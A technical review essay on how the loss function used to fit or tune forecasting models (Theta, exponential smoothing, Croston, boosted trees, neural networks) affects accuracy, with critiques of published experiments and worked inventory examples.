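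Using a different set-up for each frequency would gain little. Even choosing the best sAPE version for each one with hindsight would give an overall sMAPE of 12.82, only 0.03 better than using (d) for everything. The set-ups also stay in the same order if every series counts equally in the overall score, which reduces the influence of the monthly ones. The scores then run from 12.55 for (d) to 12.72 for (h), against 12.82 for the classic method.

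### How strong the evidence is

The study's only significance test ranks nine methods, the classic method and the eight versions tuned with sAPE, by their error on each series. It then averages each method's ranks over all series and puts an interval around each average. Two methods differ significantly at the 5% level if their intervals do not overlap. All eight tuned versions ranked significantly better than the classic method, and (h) ranked significantly worse than the other seven. Set-ups (a) to (d) did not differ significantly from the best. The test did not include the versions tuned with AE or SE, so it provides no evidence on whether the choice of loss matters.

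Set-up (d) had the lowest average error, but (c) had the best average rank, and (b) also ranked ahead of (d). Ranks reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, so a few large errors affect them less than they affect averages. These results don't justify a strong preference for (d). The 0.03 difference in average error between (c) and (d) is about 1,110 percentage points spread over 37,014 forecasts, and a change of 62 points in the sMAPE of a single monthly series could produce it. Fiorucci and colleagues found in 2016 that a few very large errors strongly influence sMAPE on these data. The two papers' scores for the classic method, 13.09 and 13.05, also differ by more than those of (c) and (d).

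The authors' R function for this tuning uses set-up (c), sAPE and the same nine candidates by default, according to its help page, *Optimised Theta Method* (Fiorucci and Louzada, 2025).

The rank test may overstate how clearly tuning beats the classic method. Its usual intervals assume that, if all nine methods were equally good, every ordering of them would be equally likely. But the other eight are versions of one method, so they tend to beat the classic method together or lose to it together. The classic method therefore ranks first or last more often than the intervals allow for. Also, (h) has a significantly better rank, but its average error is only 0.02 lower, which is of no practical use.

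A more basic problem is that Fioruci and colleagues used the M3 test data to decide which of the eight set-ups for choosing θ works best. The lowest of the eight scores is therefore partly the result of luck, just as the lowest validation error is when a forecaster compares candidate values, and the gain of 0.24 for (d) is probably somewhat too high. The gain of 0.13 for (a) is a safer figure, because many forecasters would have chosen in advance to use a fixed origin with a window equal to the horizon. Someone picking a set-up at random could have expected the average score of 12.94, a gain of 0.15. With 3,003 series, Fioruci and colleagues could have avoided the problem by choosing the set-up on half of them and reporting accuracy on the other half.

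The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the baseline was the winning method from a competition with 24 entrants on these same data, and a winner's score usually includes some good luck. The study's version was close to the winning entry, although the original forecasters used other values of θ and other ways of extending the lines for some frequencies. Improving on this baseline is harder than improving on a typical method.

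In the 2016 article, the team estimated θ together with α and the starting level from one-step errors, without a validation window. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, later used the window formula on new data, but to set the weights for combining forecasts from Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. This combination came fifth in the M4-Competition. The result supports using the window formula to compare methods on past data, but it does not test the choice of θ. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2024), in *The structural Theta method and its predictive performance in the M4-Competition*, report that a newer version of Theta outperforms the earlier variants on the M4 data, so anyone choosing a Theta method today has reason to look beyond the 2015 one.

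## What other experiments found about the loss

The tuning loss mattered little in the Theta study, but the candidates there had most of their forecast in common. Experiments with exponential smoothing gave the loss more influence by using it to choose all the smoothing parameters. The differences were still mostly small, with some large exceptions.

### The M-Competition study

*Exponential smoothing* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1991) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Makridakis and Hibon applied three methods to the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, a predecessor of the M3. The methods were SES; Holt's method, which estimates a slope as well as a level and continues the latest slope in a straight line; and damped smoothing, which works like Holt's method but gradually flattens the slope.

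For each series, Makridakis and Hibon used a grid search to find the parameters that minimised one of five losses on the one-step errors in the historical data: the mean absolute error, the mean absolute percentage error, the median absolute percentage error, the mean squared error and the mean cubed error. They combined each loss with seven ways of setting the starting level and slope, or five for SES, which has no slope. The usual way is to take them from a least-squares line through the history. Other ways are to run the method backwards through the data first, use the first third of the history as a warm-up, take the first few values, or set the level or slope to zero. The forecasts ran 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead.

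For SES, the average MAPE across all 25 combinations ranged only from 16.7% to 17.1%. For damped smoothing it ranged from 16.7% to 17.7%, and for Holt's method from 18.7% to about 30%. These are the results with least-squares starting values:

| Method | Absolute | Absolute percentage | Median percentage | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SES | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Holt's method | 19.8 | 19.9 | 27.6 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
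| Damped smoothing | 16.9 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 |

The median percentage error was the worst loss for Holt's method with every set of starting values. It depends only on the middle error, so the size of the worst errors doesn't affect it. A parameter value with errors of 1%, 1%, 1%, 20% and 30% scores better under this loss than one with five errors of 2%. This loss is easy to confuse with absolute error, which is minimized by forecasting the median outcome but still counts every error.

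Squared error was the best loss for Holt's method, or tied for best, with six of the seven sets of starting values. Makridakis and Hibon slightly overstated the case when they concluded that the choice of loss does not matter as long as forecasters avoid the median. When the starting level came from least squares and the starting slope was zero, Holt's method had an average MAPE of 19.2% with absolute error, 21.8% with squared error and 25.0% with cubed error.

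### Whether matching helped

Makridakis and Hibon found no correspondence between the loss used for fitting and the measure on which the forecasts did best. For damped smoothing, fitting by percentage error gave the lowest MAPE, or tied for it, with five of the seven sets of starting values, but its lead was never more than 0.3 points. For Holt's method, fitting by squared error usually gave a lower MAPE than fitting by percentage error.

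Matching the fitting loss to the evaluation measure did no better when that measure was MAE. With least-squares starting values, damped smoothing had a 9% lower MAE when fitted by squared error than when fitted by absolute error. But the MAE was averaged in original units over series of very different scales, so a few series with large values may account for the difference.

The study can't show whether using squared error as the loss function gives forecasts with the lowest squared error. Makridakis and Hibon calculated the MSE of the forecasts but left it out of their tables because it was too unstable. Removing as few as six series often reduced the average by a factor of 10,000.

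Their significance test was also too weak to detect small effects. For damped smoothing on 165 yearly series, an analysis of variance found no significant difference between losses or between starting values. The test treated the results for each combination of loss and starting value as if they came from separate series, so the large differences between easy and hard series counted as noise. Given the published variance, the results for two losses would have had to differ by about two percentage points to be significant. Comparing the losses within each series would have been more sensitive.

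Makridakis and Hibon also tried asymmetric losses, in which an over-forecast counted 35% to 95% as much as an under-forecast of the same size. For SES, most changes in accuracy were in the second decimal place. Damped smoothing did best with a weight of 50%, and its gains were consistent but small at horizons of twelve periods or more. However, they evaluated these forecasts with the same symmetric measures as before. Someone who uses an asymmetric loss wants fewer costly shortages and may accept a higher MAE to get them, but the experiment did not measure shortages.

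### The telephone series

To check their conclusions, Makridakis and Hibon repeated the experiment on 261 monthly series from the telephone company AT&T. All had a strong downward trend and little or no seasonality. With least-squares starting values, the average MAPEs were:

| Method | Absolute | Absolute percentage | Median percentage | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SES | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
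| Holt's method | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Damped smoothing | 12.6 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

SES again gave almost the same result with every loss, but for damped smoothing the highest error was 45% above the lowest. Even between the two most common losses, absolute error gave a MAPE 21% higher than squared error did. Fitting by percentage error matched the evaluation measure, MAPE, but was the worst choice for Holt's method and the second worst for damped smoothing.

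No loss was consistently best or worst for damped smoothing, which Makridakis and Hibon noted in taking these results as support for their conclusion. But the differences were sometimes large. When the starting level was zero, the median loss gave 13.9% and the other four gave between 17.4% and 18.2%. A forecaster using damped smoothing on these series would have had good reason to compare losses.

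The trend probably explains much of the difference. Holt's method, which never flattens a trend, had an error of 9.1% with squared error. Damped smoothing came close, at 9.4%, with cubed error. This would be expected if cubed error led to little damping and the other losses to more, but the article does not report the fitted parameters. The 261 series also came from one company and moved in similar ways, so they provide less evidence than 261 independent series would.

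### Matching in practice

Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and Loss Functions*, had already argued that matching is impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes. Warehouse managers may care most about shortages, while the finance department needs accurate totals. Tuning a separate forecast for each is now practical, but the two departments would then plan with different sales figures.

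They also saw little evidence that matching would affect the comparison between forecasting methods, and concluded that this problem did not affect the results of forecasting competitions. Matching could still improve the forecasts without changing the ranking, if every method loses the same amount of accuracy through a mismatched loss. The ranking is less reliable when only some methods are matched, a practice that Hewamalage and colleagues criticize.

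They also found that good performance on MSE in the M-Competition came entirely from a small number of the 1,001 series, because the series differed in scale. Suppose a company has 1,000 small products with typical errors of 10 units and one large product with a typical error of 1,000. The large product accounts for 91% of the total squared error but only 9% of the total absolute error. If the company tunes one parameter for all its products by squared error, it is in effect tuning for the large one. Dividing each product's errors by a scaling factor first avoids this. The problem does not arise if the company tunes each product separately.

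Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, re-examined whether forecasts get worse when the in-sample loss differs from the out-of-sample measure. They also asked whether the ranking of methods depends on the measure. In a large comparison based on average ranks, they found only small discrepancies between measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors.

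If two measures rank methods almost identically, a forecaster choosing one method for thousands of series will usually choose the same one with either measure. Average ranks are less useful for choosing a method for a single series, and they don't show how large the errors are.

### Why the effects are often small

A loss can change the parameters considerably without changing the accuracy of the forecasts much. Suppose the level of a series drifts in such a way that SES with a particular value α* gives the best possible forecasts. Using a different α multiplies the expected squared one-step error by

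$$1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha^*)^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

If α* is 0.3, an α of 0.4 raises the expected squared error by 1.6% and an α of 0.2 raises it by 2.8%, but the RMSE rises by only 0.8% and 1.4%. So if minimizing absolute error gives an α of 0.2 and minimizing squared error gives 0.4, the forecasts will be almost equally accurate. At twelve steps ahead, the percentage increases are about half as large, because the unpredictable changes after the forecast origin add to the error whatever α is. A very poor choice still matters, since an α of 0.8 raises the one-step RMSE by 12%.

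Everette Gardner, an expert on exponential smoothing, suggested another reason to Makridakis and Hibon: the fitted parameters compensate for different starting values and losses. For example, if the starting level in SES is 50 units too low, the forecast after 20 periods is still about 6 units too low with an α of 0.1, but only about 0.6 too low with an α of 0.2. Fitting can therefore offset a bad starting level with a higher α.

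It is harder to verify whether the fitted parameters compensate for the choice of loss. In damped smoothing, a loss that makes the slope respond faster to new data may also lead to more damping, leaving the forecast much the same. The M-Competition results are compatible with this, but confirming it would require comparing the fitted parameters.

Holt's method has no damping to offset a badly estimated slope. If two losses lead to slopes that differ by one unit a month, the slopes alone make the forecasts differ by 18 units after 18 months. If damping reduces the slope by 10% each month, the difference is about 7.6 units. In the M-Competition data, the average MAPE of Holt's method one period ahead was 9.5% with the median loss and 8.7% with squared error. At 18 months, it was 50.0% with the median loss and 33.6% with squared error.

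Averaging over many series also hides differences, as in the Theta study. Makridakis and Hibon restricted their conclusion to automatic forecasting of many series, and left open whether an expert forecasting a single series would gain from choosing the loss carefully. Gardner (2006) adds in a later review, *Exponential smoothing*, that the conclusion may fail for series with significant outliers. Gardner prefers absolute error for these series but knows of exceptions, and recommends trying both absolute and squared error on many series.

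MAPE can still mislead a forecaster choosing between candidates that differ systematically in level, because it favors low forecasts, the bias Tofallis set out to avoid. This bias has less room to affect the choice of a parameter that mainly changes how quickly a forecast reacts.

### From fitting losses to tuning losses

The exponential smoothing study varied the loss used to fit a model, and the 1988 and 2022 papers were also about the fitting loss. None of them varied the loss on a validation window, so their results apply only indirectly to tuning.

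A validation window usually gives the loss less information than the fitting data does. Five years of monthly data provide about 60 one-step errors for fitting, but a fixed 18-month window provides only 18, and neighbouring errors often have the same sign. Two losses are therefore more likely to rank candidates differently by chance. But a forecaster comparing a few sensible candidates cannot go as far wrong as software that can set the level, slope and damping parameters all at once.

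Makridakis and Hibon recommended spending less effort on the fitting loss and more on minimising errors several steps ahead and choosing models by their accuracy on later data. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023), a study of exponential smoothing on M4-Competition data, found that simple in-sample error measures can still select models effectively, especially when they focus on the most recent observations. This fits the Theta results, in which the window set-up that ignored the latest data performed worst.

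### Recent experiments on the tuning loss

González and Parada (2025), in *Hierarchical Evaluation Function*, varied the tuning loss directly. They tuned 19 kinds of model, from SES to neural networks, on 1,354 series from the M3, M4 and M5 competitions and the retailer Walmart. One loss was MAE. The other was a composite:

$$(1-R^2)+\frac{MAE}{\bar y}+0.5\,\frac{RMSE}{\bar y}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the training data, and R² is one minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared deviations of the actual values from their mean. The composite also adds a penalty of 20% to 80% for large errors or negative forecasts. Two of its three terms depend on squared errors, so the experiment largely compares squared error with absolute error.

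The results are counts of statistically significant wins. With 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, they were:

| Measure | Grid search: composite better | Grid search: MAE better | Optuna: composite better | Optuna: MAE better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0 | 1,670 | 254 | 1,862 |
| RMSE | 0 | 624 | 1,574 | 361 |
| R² | 1,898 | 0 | 2,718 | 289 |

Grid search tries every candidate in a fixed set, while the program Optuna searches more selectively, here with 24 trials. The Optuna results seem to support matching the tuning loss to the evaluation metric, because tuning by MAE usually gave a lower MAE and tuning by the composite usually gave a lower RMSE.

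The grid-search results cast doubt on this interpretation. Tuning by MAE won 1,670 comparisons on MAE and lost none. On new data, a tuned model should sometimes lose by chance. A perfect record would be expected if the same data were used for both tuning and evaluation, because the candidate chosen for the lowest MAE could not then lose on MAE. González and Parada describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation window, which makes it more likely that they tuned and evaluated on the same data.

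The counts for R² and RMSE also contradict each other. For a given set of actual values, a lower RMSE always means a higher R². Yet under grid search the composite won every significant comparison on R² and lost every one on RMSE. At least one of these measures must come from different data or a different formula. The RMSE losses under grid search also contradict the paper's claim that the composite consistently improves RMSE with every search method.

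Even if the calculations were sound, counts of wins would not measure how much accuracy a forecaster would gain by changing the loss. The experiment suggests that the choice of loss often made no clear difference. Grid search was used with six kinds of model, giving 8,124 combinations of model and series. If each win counted is one combination, the two losses led to significantly different MAEs in only about a fifth of them.

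González and Parada (2026), in *An Adaptive Model Selection Framework for Demand Forecasting under Horizon-Induced Degradation*, tuned all the models on the composite and varied only the measure for choosing between them. The simplest rule was to choose the model with the lowest RMSSE, the squared-error counterpart of MASE. Another was to rank the models on several measures, including MAE, RMSE, R² and MAPE, and add up the ranks. The most elaborate was to combine RMSSE with MAE, bias and sMAPE on regular series, and use RMSSE alone on irregular ones.

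They evaluated the choices on twelve later periods by how closely total forecast demand matched total actual demand. The elaborate rule and RMSSE alone did not differ significantly. Adding up ranks was significantly worse on the M3, M4 and M5 series, but mostly no different on the Walmart series.

The elaborate rule and RMSSE tied partly because they make the same choice on irregular series. The evaluation measure may also favor RMSSE, since squared error suits forecasts that will be added together. Errors can also cancel in a total, so forecasts of 50 and 150 get a perfect score if actual demand was 100 in both periods. The experiment is therefore better evidence about planning total purchases than about forecasting each week accurately. For planning total purchases, it gives little reason to replace a single squared-error measure with a more complicated rule.

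## Cases where the loss changes the forecasts a lot

In most of the experiments with exponential smoothing, changing the loss had little effect on accuracy. It has far more effect when demand is often zero, when series of very different sizes share one parameter, or when a model is flexible enough to raise or lower all its forecasts to suit the loss.

### Demand with many zeros

Spare parts and slow-selling products often go many periods without a sale, a pattern that forecasters call intermittent demand. Suppose a part sells 10 units in 40% of weeks and nothing in the other 60%, with no pattern over time. Its mean demand is 4 and its median is 0. The expected errors of three constant forecasts are:

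| Forecast | AE | SE | sAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **4.0** | 40 | 80% or 200% |
| 4 | 4.8 | **24** | 154% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 60 | 120% |

Under absolute error, the best forecast is that the part will never sell. The sAPE result depends on the software, because a forecast of 0 for a week without sales gives 0/0. If the software counts that as no error, the zero forecast averages 80% and is the best of the three. If the software leaves those weeks out, the zero forecast averages 200% and is the worst. Every positive forecast scores 200% in a week without sales, so only the weeks with sales affect the choice among positive forecasts, and the best forecast is then 10.

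Tuning by absolute error pulls forecasts towards zero only if the parameter can lower them. In SES it can't. As with the lognormal sales earlier, α does not change the average forecast, which here is 4. A forecast F between 0 and 10 has an expected absolute error of

$$0.6F + 0.4(10-F) = 4 + 0.2F$$

so every α has the same expected absolute error, 4.8. A forecaster who tunes α by absolute error is choosing it by chance. The expected squared error is 48/(2 − α), which rises from 25.3 at α = 0.1 to 40 at α = 0.8, so squared error correctly favors a low α.

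With other methods, tuning on absolute error can lower the forecasts. Croston's method, a standard choice for intermittent demand, uses SES to estimate the average order size and the average interval between orders, then divides the first by the second. For this part it gives about 10/2.5 = 4. The result tends to be slightly too high, so the Syntetos–Boylan version multiplies it by 1 − α/2, where α is the smoothing parameter for the intervals. At α = 1 this correction is too strong, and the forecasts average only 3.05. That reduces the expected absolute error from 4.8 to 4.6 but raises the expected squared error from 24 to 27.7.

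*On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection* (Kourentzes, 2014) compares five fitting losses on 3,000 series of car-parts sales, each 24 months long. Two are absolute and squared error. A third adds up errors over time, the way surpluses and shortages build up in a warehouse. The other two are new "rate" losses, which compare each forecast with average demand so far instead of demand in that month. If sales over five months are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the rate losses compare the fifth month's forecast with 2, while absolute and squared error compare it with 0.

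The rate losses had average ranks of 2.86 and 2.87 out of five, compared with 3.01 for squared error, 3.04 for absolute error and 3.22 for the accumulated error. These differences are modest, since equally good losses would all average 3, but the rate losses were significantly better overall. Absolute and squared error also led to smoothing parameters much higher than the 0.05 to 0.3 that earlier research recommends, and these high values made the forecasts jump after each order.

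Kourentzes then simulated a warehouse that reorders monthly and loses any sale it cannot fill. With the rate losses, the warehouse ran out less often and held less stock. Absolute error did especially badly with the Syntetos–Boylan method, as one would expect if tuning on it led to high parameters, which lower that method's forecasts. The rate losses also did better in a second simulation with 5,000 artificial series.

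These parts were not very intermittent, with an average interval between orders of at most two months. Tuning on absolute error may harm forecasts more when series are sparser. The rate losses also have a weakness, because they favor forecasts close to the long-run average even when a part is going out of use. Kourentzes makes these losses the default in *Package {tsintermittent}*, which is R software for intermittent demand.

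The effect is larger in sparser data. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated demand with about 70% zeros and forecast it with TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google trained on many other series. The network estimates a distribution, from which the user can take the median or approximate the mean. The ranges below cover four lengths of series. RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
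|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, approximate mean | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Average of past demand | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |

The two TimesFM-3 rows come from the same estimated distribution. A forecaster tuning on MASE would choose the median, whose RMSSE is barely better than that of a zero forecast and which would leave a warehouse persistently out of stock. A forecaster tuning on RMSSE would choose the mean, which has almost no bias but is no more accurate than the average of past demand.

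### One parameter for many series

A company with thousands of products may tune one parameter value for all of them, which means combining errors from different series. MAE and MASE always agree on a single series, but they can disagree on a group. Suppose the naive forecast has an average error of 100 on series A and 1 on series B:

| Candidate | Error on A | Error on B | Mean AE | Mean scaled error |
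|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | **1.00** |
| 2 | 95 | 3 | **49.0** | 1.98 |

Candidate 2 has the lower mean absolute error because its error is 5 units smaller on A and only 2 units larger on B. Candidate 1 has the lower mean scaled error because candidate 2's error is only 5% smaller on A but three times as large on B.

Each absolute error is a scaled error multiplied by the scale of its series, so averaging absolute errors gives A 100 times the weight of B. Averaging squared errors gives A 10,000 times the weight of B, which is how a few large series dominated the MSE in the M-Competition. Dividing each error by the naive error of its series before averaging gives A and B equal weight. sAPE gives more weight to series that are hard to forecast relative to their level.

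Which candidate wins therefore depends on the mix of products. Under absolute error, candidate 1 wins if there are at least three series like B for each one like A. Under squared error, it wins only if there are at least 122. With scaled errors, candidate 2 wins only if there are more than 40 series like A for each one like B.

Equal weights are not always right. Candidate 2 is better for the company if a unit of A costs as much as a unit of B and every missing or surplus unit does the same harm. If unit costs differ, the forecaster can multiply each absolute error by the cost of a unit before adding the errors up. Scaled errors make more sense when the series are in different units or when each series matters equally.

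Scaling can also give too much weight to products that rarely sell. If a part sold 5 units once in 50 weeks, its average naive error is only about 0.2. Forecasting its mean demand of 0.1 instead of zero adds about 0.5 to the scaled error in every week without an order. If a company has many such parts, tuning a shared parameter on this loss could make forecasts too low for its other products.

Neural networks trained on many series at once have the same problem. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether to calculate the training loss before or after converting forecasts back to their original units. Calculating it afterwards multiplies the influence of each series by a power of its scale, and networks trained this way learned the series in order of scale. If the loss is calculated before the conversion, multiplying a series by any positive constant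 does not affect training.

In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026), a network trained without rescaling had the worst forecasts on every measure. Late in training, its training loss still fell below that of the worst rescaled version, so a lower training loss did not mean more accurate forecasts. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weights, because rescaling also changes the network's inputs.

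The usual scaling factors need care when series contain many zeros. In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs for each series by its average non-zero value, because the overall average can be far below one. For the part that sold 5 units once in 50 weeks, the overall average is 0.1, so dividing by it would turn that sale into 50, while dividing by the average non-zero value turns it into 1.

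### Boosted trees and neural networks

The choice of loss can change the forecasts of boosted trees and neural networks much more than those of SES. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups and gives each group the forecast that minimises the training loss. For a group of weeks like those of the spare part, that forecast is 4 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the loss can change their sum just as much. Training can also adjust a neural network's output this much to suit the loss.

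People who build these models use a loss at three stages:

- Training minimises the training loss, which is another name for the fitting loss.
- Early stopping ends training when a loss on the validation window stops improving, so that the model does not go on to fit noise. In effect, it tunes the length of training.
- The choice of hyperparameters, such as the size of the trees, uses a loss on the validation window to compare finished models.

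Early stopping and hyperparameter choice use a tuning loss, but they can only choose among the models that training produces. If training minimises absolute error on the spare part, every reasonably well-trained model forecasts close to zero, and choosing by squared error can't raise the forecasts to 4. If training minimises squared error and the forecaster chooses by absolute error, the models forecast about 4 on average, but the forecaster tends to choose models whose forecasts are too low.

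Damato and colleagues used the same loss at all three stages where they could. They compared models on more than 40,000 intermittent series, held back one horizon for validation and the next for testing, and trained each model to estimate a distribution of demand. The loss was the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the actual values were improbable under the estimated distribution. They also used it to decide when to stop training the networks and to choose among 100 hyperparameter combinations for boosted trees. They kept the networks' default hyperparameters because tuning them would have taken too much computing.

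When a model is trained on a likelihood, the loss depends on the type of distribution assumed. In a small network called TiDE, Damato and colleagues replaced the negative binomial, a common distribution for counts, with the Tweedie distribution, which combines a probability of zero with a long upper tail. The scaled error of the median forecasts changed by at most 0.02 on any of the five datasets. But the scaled error of the 99% quantile, the level that demand should exceed in only 1% of periods, fell on every dataset, by 0.13 to 0.97. For comparison, taking the quantile directly from each item's past sales gave a scaled error of 1.24 on the dataset with the smallest fall and 7.06 on the one with the largest. The choice of training loss can therefore matter a great deal for safety stock even when it hardly affects the median.

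For ordinary point forecasts, the gains from a new training loss tend to be smaller. *RI-Loss* (2025) proposes a loss that also uses information in the residuals, and reports that it beat squared error in 133 of 160 tests with five neural networks. On average, it reduced MSE by 9.4% and MAE by 6.9% for the Informer network, and by 5.2% and 4.4% for the simpler DLinear. Since both measures improved, the gain probably does not come from moving the forecasts between the mean and the median.

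The same paper compares the new loss with absolute error in four tests on one dataset. Switching to the new loss changed the results for DLinear and another network by less than 2%, while Informer improved by up to 8%. But Informer's errors were more than five times as large as those of the other two, so the network that improved most was a poor choice for those data.

When the models are already trained, the effect of the tuning loss depends on how many choices the forecaster makes with it. *QuitoBench* (2026) compared MAE and MSE on 232,200 forecasting tasks. The same model ranked first overall under both measures, but the best model for an individual task was the same under both in only 54.4% of tasks. In many of the remaining tasks, the two top models may be nearly equal, so this percentage does not show how much the choice of loss affects accuracy.

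The Tweedie distribution has a longer history in forecasting competitions. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* reports that other researchers gave a simpler "Tweedie loss" as one reason why tree-based models did well in the M5 competition, which used Walmart sales. For a forecast μ and an actual value y, *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) gives this loss as

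$$L = -\,y\,\frac{\mu^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho} + \frac{\mu^{2-\rho}}{2-\rho}, \qquad 1<\rho<2$$

The slope of the Tweedie loss with respect to μ is $\mu^{-\rho}(\mu - y)$, which averages zero when a constant forecast equals the mean of y. The mean therefore minimizes the loss, as it does for squared error, and the best forecast for the spare part is 4. Multiplying a series by 100 multiplies its Tweedie loss by only $100^{2-\rho}$, which is 10 when ρ = 1.5, compared with 10,000 for squared error. So the Tweedie loss doesn't pull forecasts towards zero, and large series dominate it much less than they dominate squared error. This may be why it worked well on retail sales.

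### Tuning on the cost of decisions

None of the three losses depends on how a forecast is used. Suppose a shop loses 9 dollars for each unit it is short and 1 dollar for each unit left over, and leftovers are worthless the next week. Stocking one more unit costs 1 dollar if the unit goes unsold and saves 9 dollars if it is needed. The shop should therefore add units until the probability that its stock covers demand reaches 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. In general, with a shortage cost of u and a surplus cost of o per unit, the best stock level is the q quantile of demand, where q = u/(u + o).

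The matching tuning loss is the quantile loss:

$$QL_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases}$$

At q = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error. For the spare part, the 90% quantile is 10 units, and stocking 10 units costs an average of 6 dollars a week. Stocking the mean of 4 units costs 24 dollars, and stocking nothing, which is the best forecast under absolute error, costs 36 dollars. *fable.intermittent* (2026), a paper about an R package for intermittent demand, also notes that stock control needs the upper tail of the demand distribution.

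*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) trains separate combinations of models for point forecasts, using MASE as the loss, and for estimates of the distribution, using a scaled quantile loss.

The quantile loss works well for newspapers, fresh food and other goods that do not keep. When stock carries over and deliveries take several weeks, the cost of an error depends on how much is already in stock. The quantile of total demand also differs from the sum of the weekly quantiles. For the spare part, the 90% quantiles for four separate weeks sum to 40 units, but the 90% quantile of total demand over those weeks is 30. In these cases the forecaster can simulate the warehouse over past data with each candidate value and choose the one with the lowest cost.

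*Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (2018) tested this idea on SES, using weekly sales of 229 household and personal-care products from a British manufacturer. The researchers chose α and the starting level to bring a simulated warehouse as close as possible to a target service level (the share of periods without a shortage) of 90%, 95% or 99%, rather than to minimise squared errors. For one product, α was 0.033 with squared error and 0.356 with the simulation, a far larger change than in most comparisons of conventional losses.

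On the last 52 weeks, the simulated target gave less accurate forecasts with much less bias. When deliveries took three weeks, RMSE was 3% to 6% higher than with squared error, and errors in total demand over the three weeks were 9% to 16% higher. Average bias was 32% to 62% lower. The warehouse came closer to its target service levels and had a better trade-off between stock held and sales lost, although a forecaster choosing by RMSE alone would have rejected these parameters.

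Simulated costs are harder to minimise. The service level changes only when a period switches between having a shortage and not having one, so a small change in α often has no effect. The researchers found that the cost function had wide flat areas and several local minima, so they had to start the search from many points. Searching a grid of candidate values avoids getting stuck in a local minimum, but the results are still noisy. A 99% target allows only about one shortage in the 121 weeks of data available at the first forecast origin, so a single unusual week can decide the result.

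The measure also has to count both shortages and surpluses. Soeseno, González and Chen (2023), in *Streamlined Framework for Agile Forecasting Model Development towards Efficient Inventory Management*, tried 3,000 configurations of boosted trees and simulated a warehouse that restocks according to the forecast. These are the results for monthly contraceptive demand in Côte d'Ivoire:

| Configuration chosen by | MASE | Demand not met | Days of inventory |
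|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | **1.14** | 45.9% | 28.4 |
| Demand not met | 1.34 | **34.1%** | 42.7 |
| Days of inventory | 1.39 | 61.6% | **20.0** |

Choosing by unmet demand instead of MASE meets almost 12% more of total demand but keeps goods in stock 50% longer. A health programme might gladly accept that trade-off. Choosing by days of inventory alone makes little sense, because holding no stock minimises them. On Walmart sales, choosing this way left 21% of demand unmet, compared with 3.5% when choosing by MASE.

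The benefits may be smaller on new data. Across four datasets and two kinds of model, every configuration had the best result on the measure used to choose it, which suggests that Soeseno and colleagues chose the configurations and reported their results on the same data.

Tuning on a simulated cost is worthwhile when the forecast is used for a single decision, the costs of that decision are roughly known, and the history includes a fair number of shortages. If the costs are known but shortages are rare, I would tune the forecast by squared error and use the simulation only to set the safety stock. If several departments use the forecast for different decisions, squared error is usually better, because mean forecasts can be added up and each department can allow for its own costs afterwards.

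## Checking whether the tuned value can be trusted

The candidate with the smallest validation error usually has a larger error on new data. It came first partly because it is good and partly because the held-out periods happened to suit it, and the second advantage doesn't carry over to new data. The forecaster needs to know how much of its lead could be luck and how much worse the forecasts would be if the choice were wrong.

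### How much of a lead is luck

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, each with an expected absolute error of 100 units. Their average errors on the validation window vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, which is about what 57 independent, normally distributed forecast errors would give. If these variations are independent across candidates, the lowest of the ten averages is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, or 84.6. The selected candidate therefore appears to beat the default value by about 15%, even though it is no better.

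Luck rarely affects candidates separately, because they all forecast the same periods. An unexpected jump in sales hurts every candidate, and this shared part cancels out when the forecaster compares them. If s is the standard deviation of each measurement and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the expected apparent gain from m equally good candidates is

$$c_m\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_m$ is the expected value of the largest of m standard normal numbers. With s = 10, the apparent gains in units are:

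| Candidates | $c_m$ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

Neighbouring values of a smoothing parameter give nearly the same forecasts, so their correlation is close to one and luck adds little to the measured accuracy of the best value. Luck matters more when the candidates are different methods, or combinations of several parameters that give quite different forecasts.

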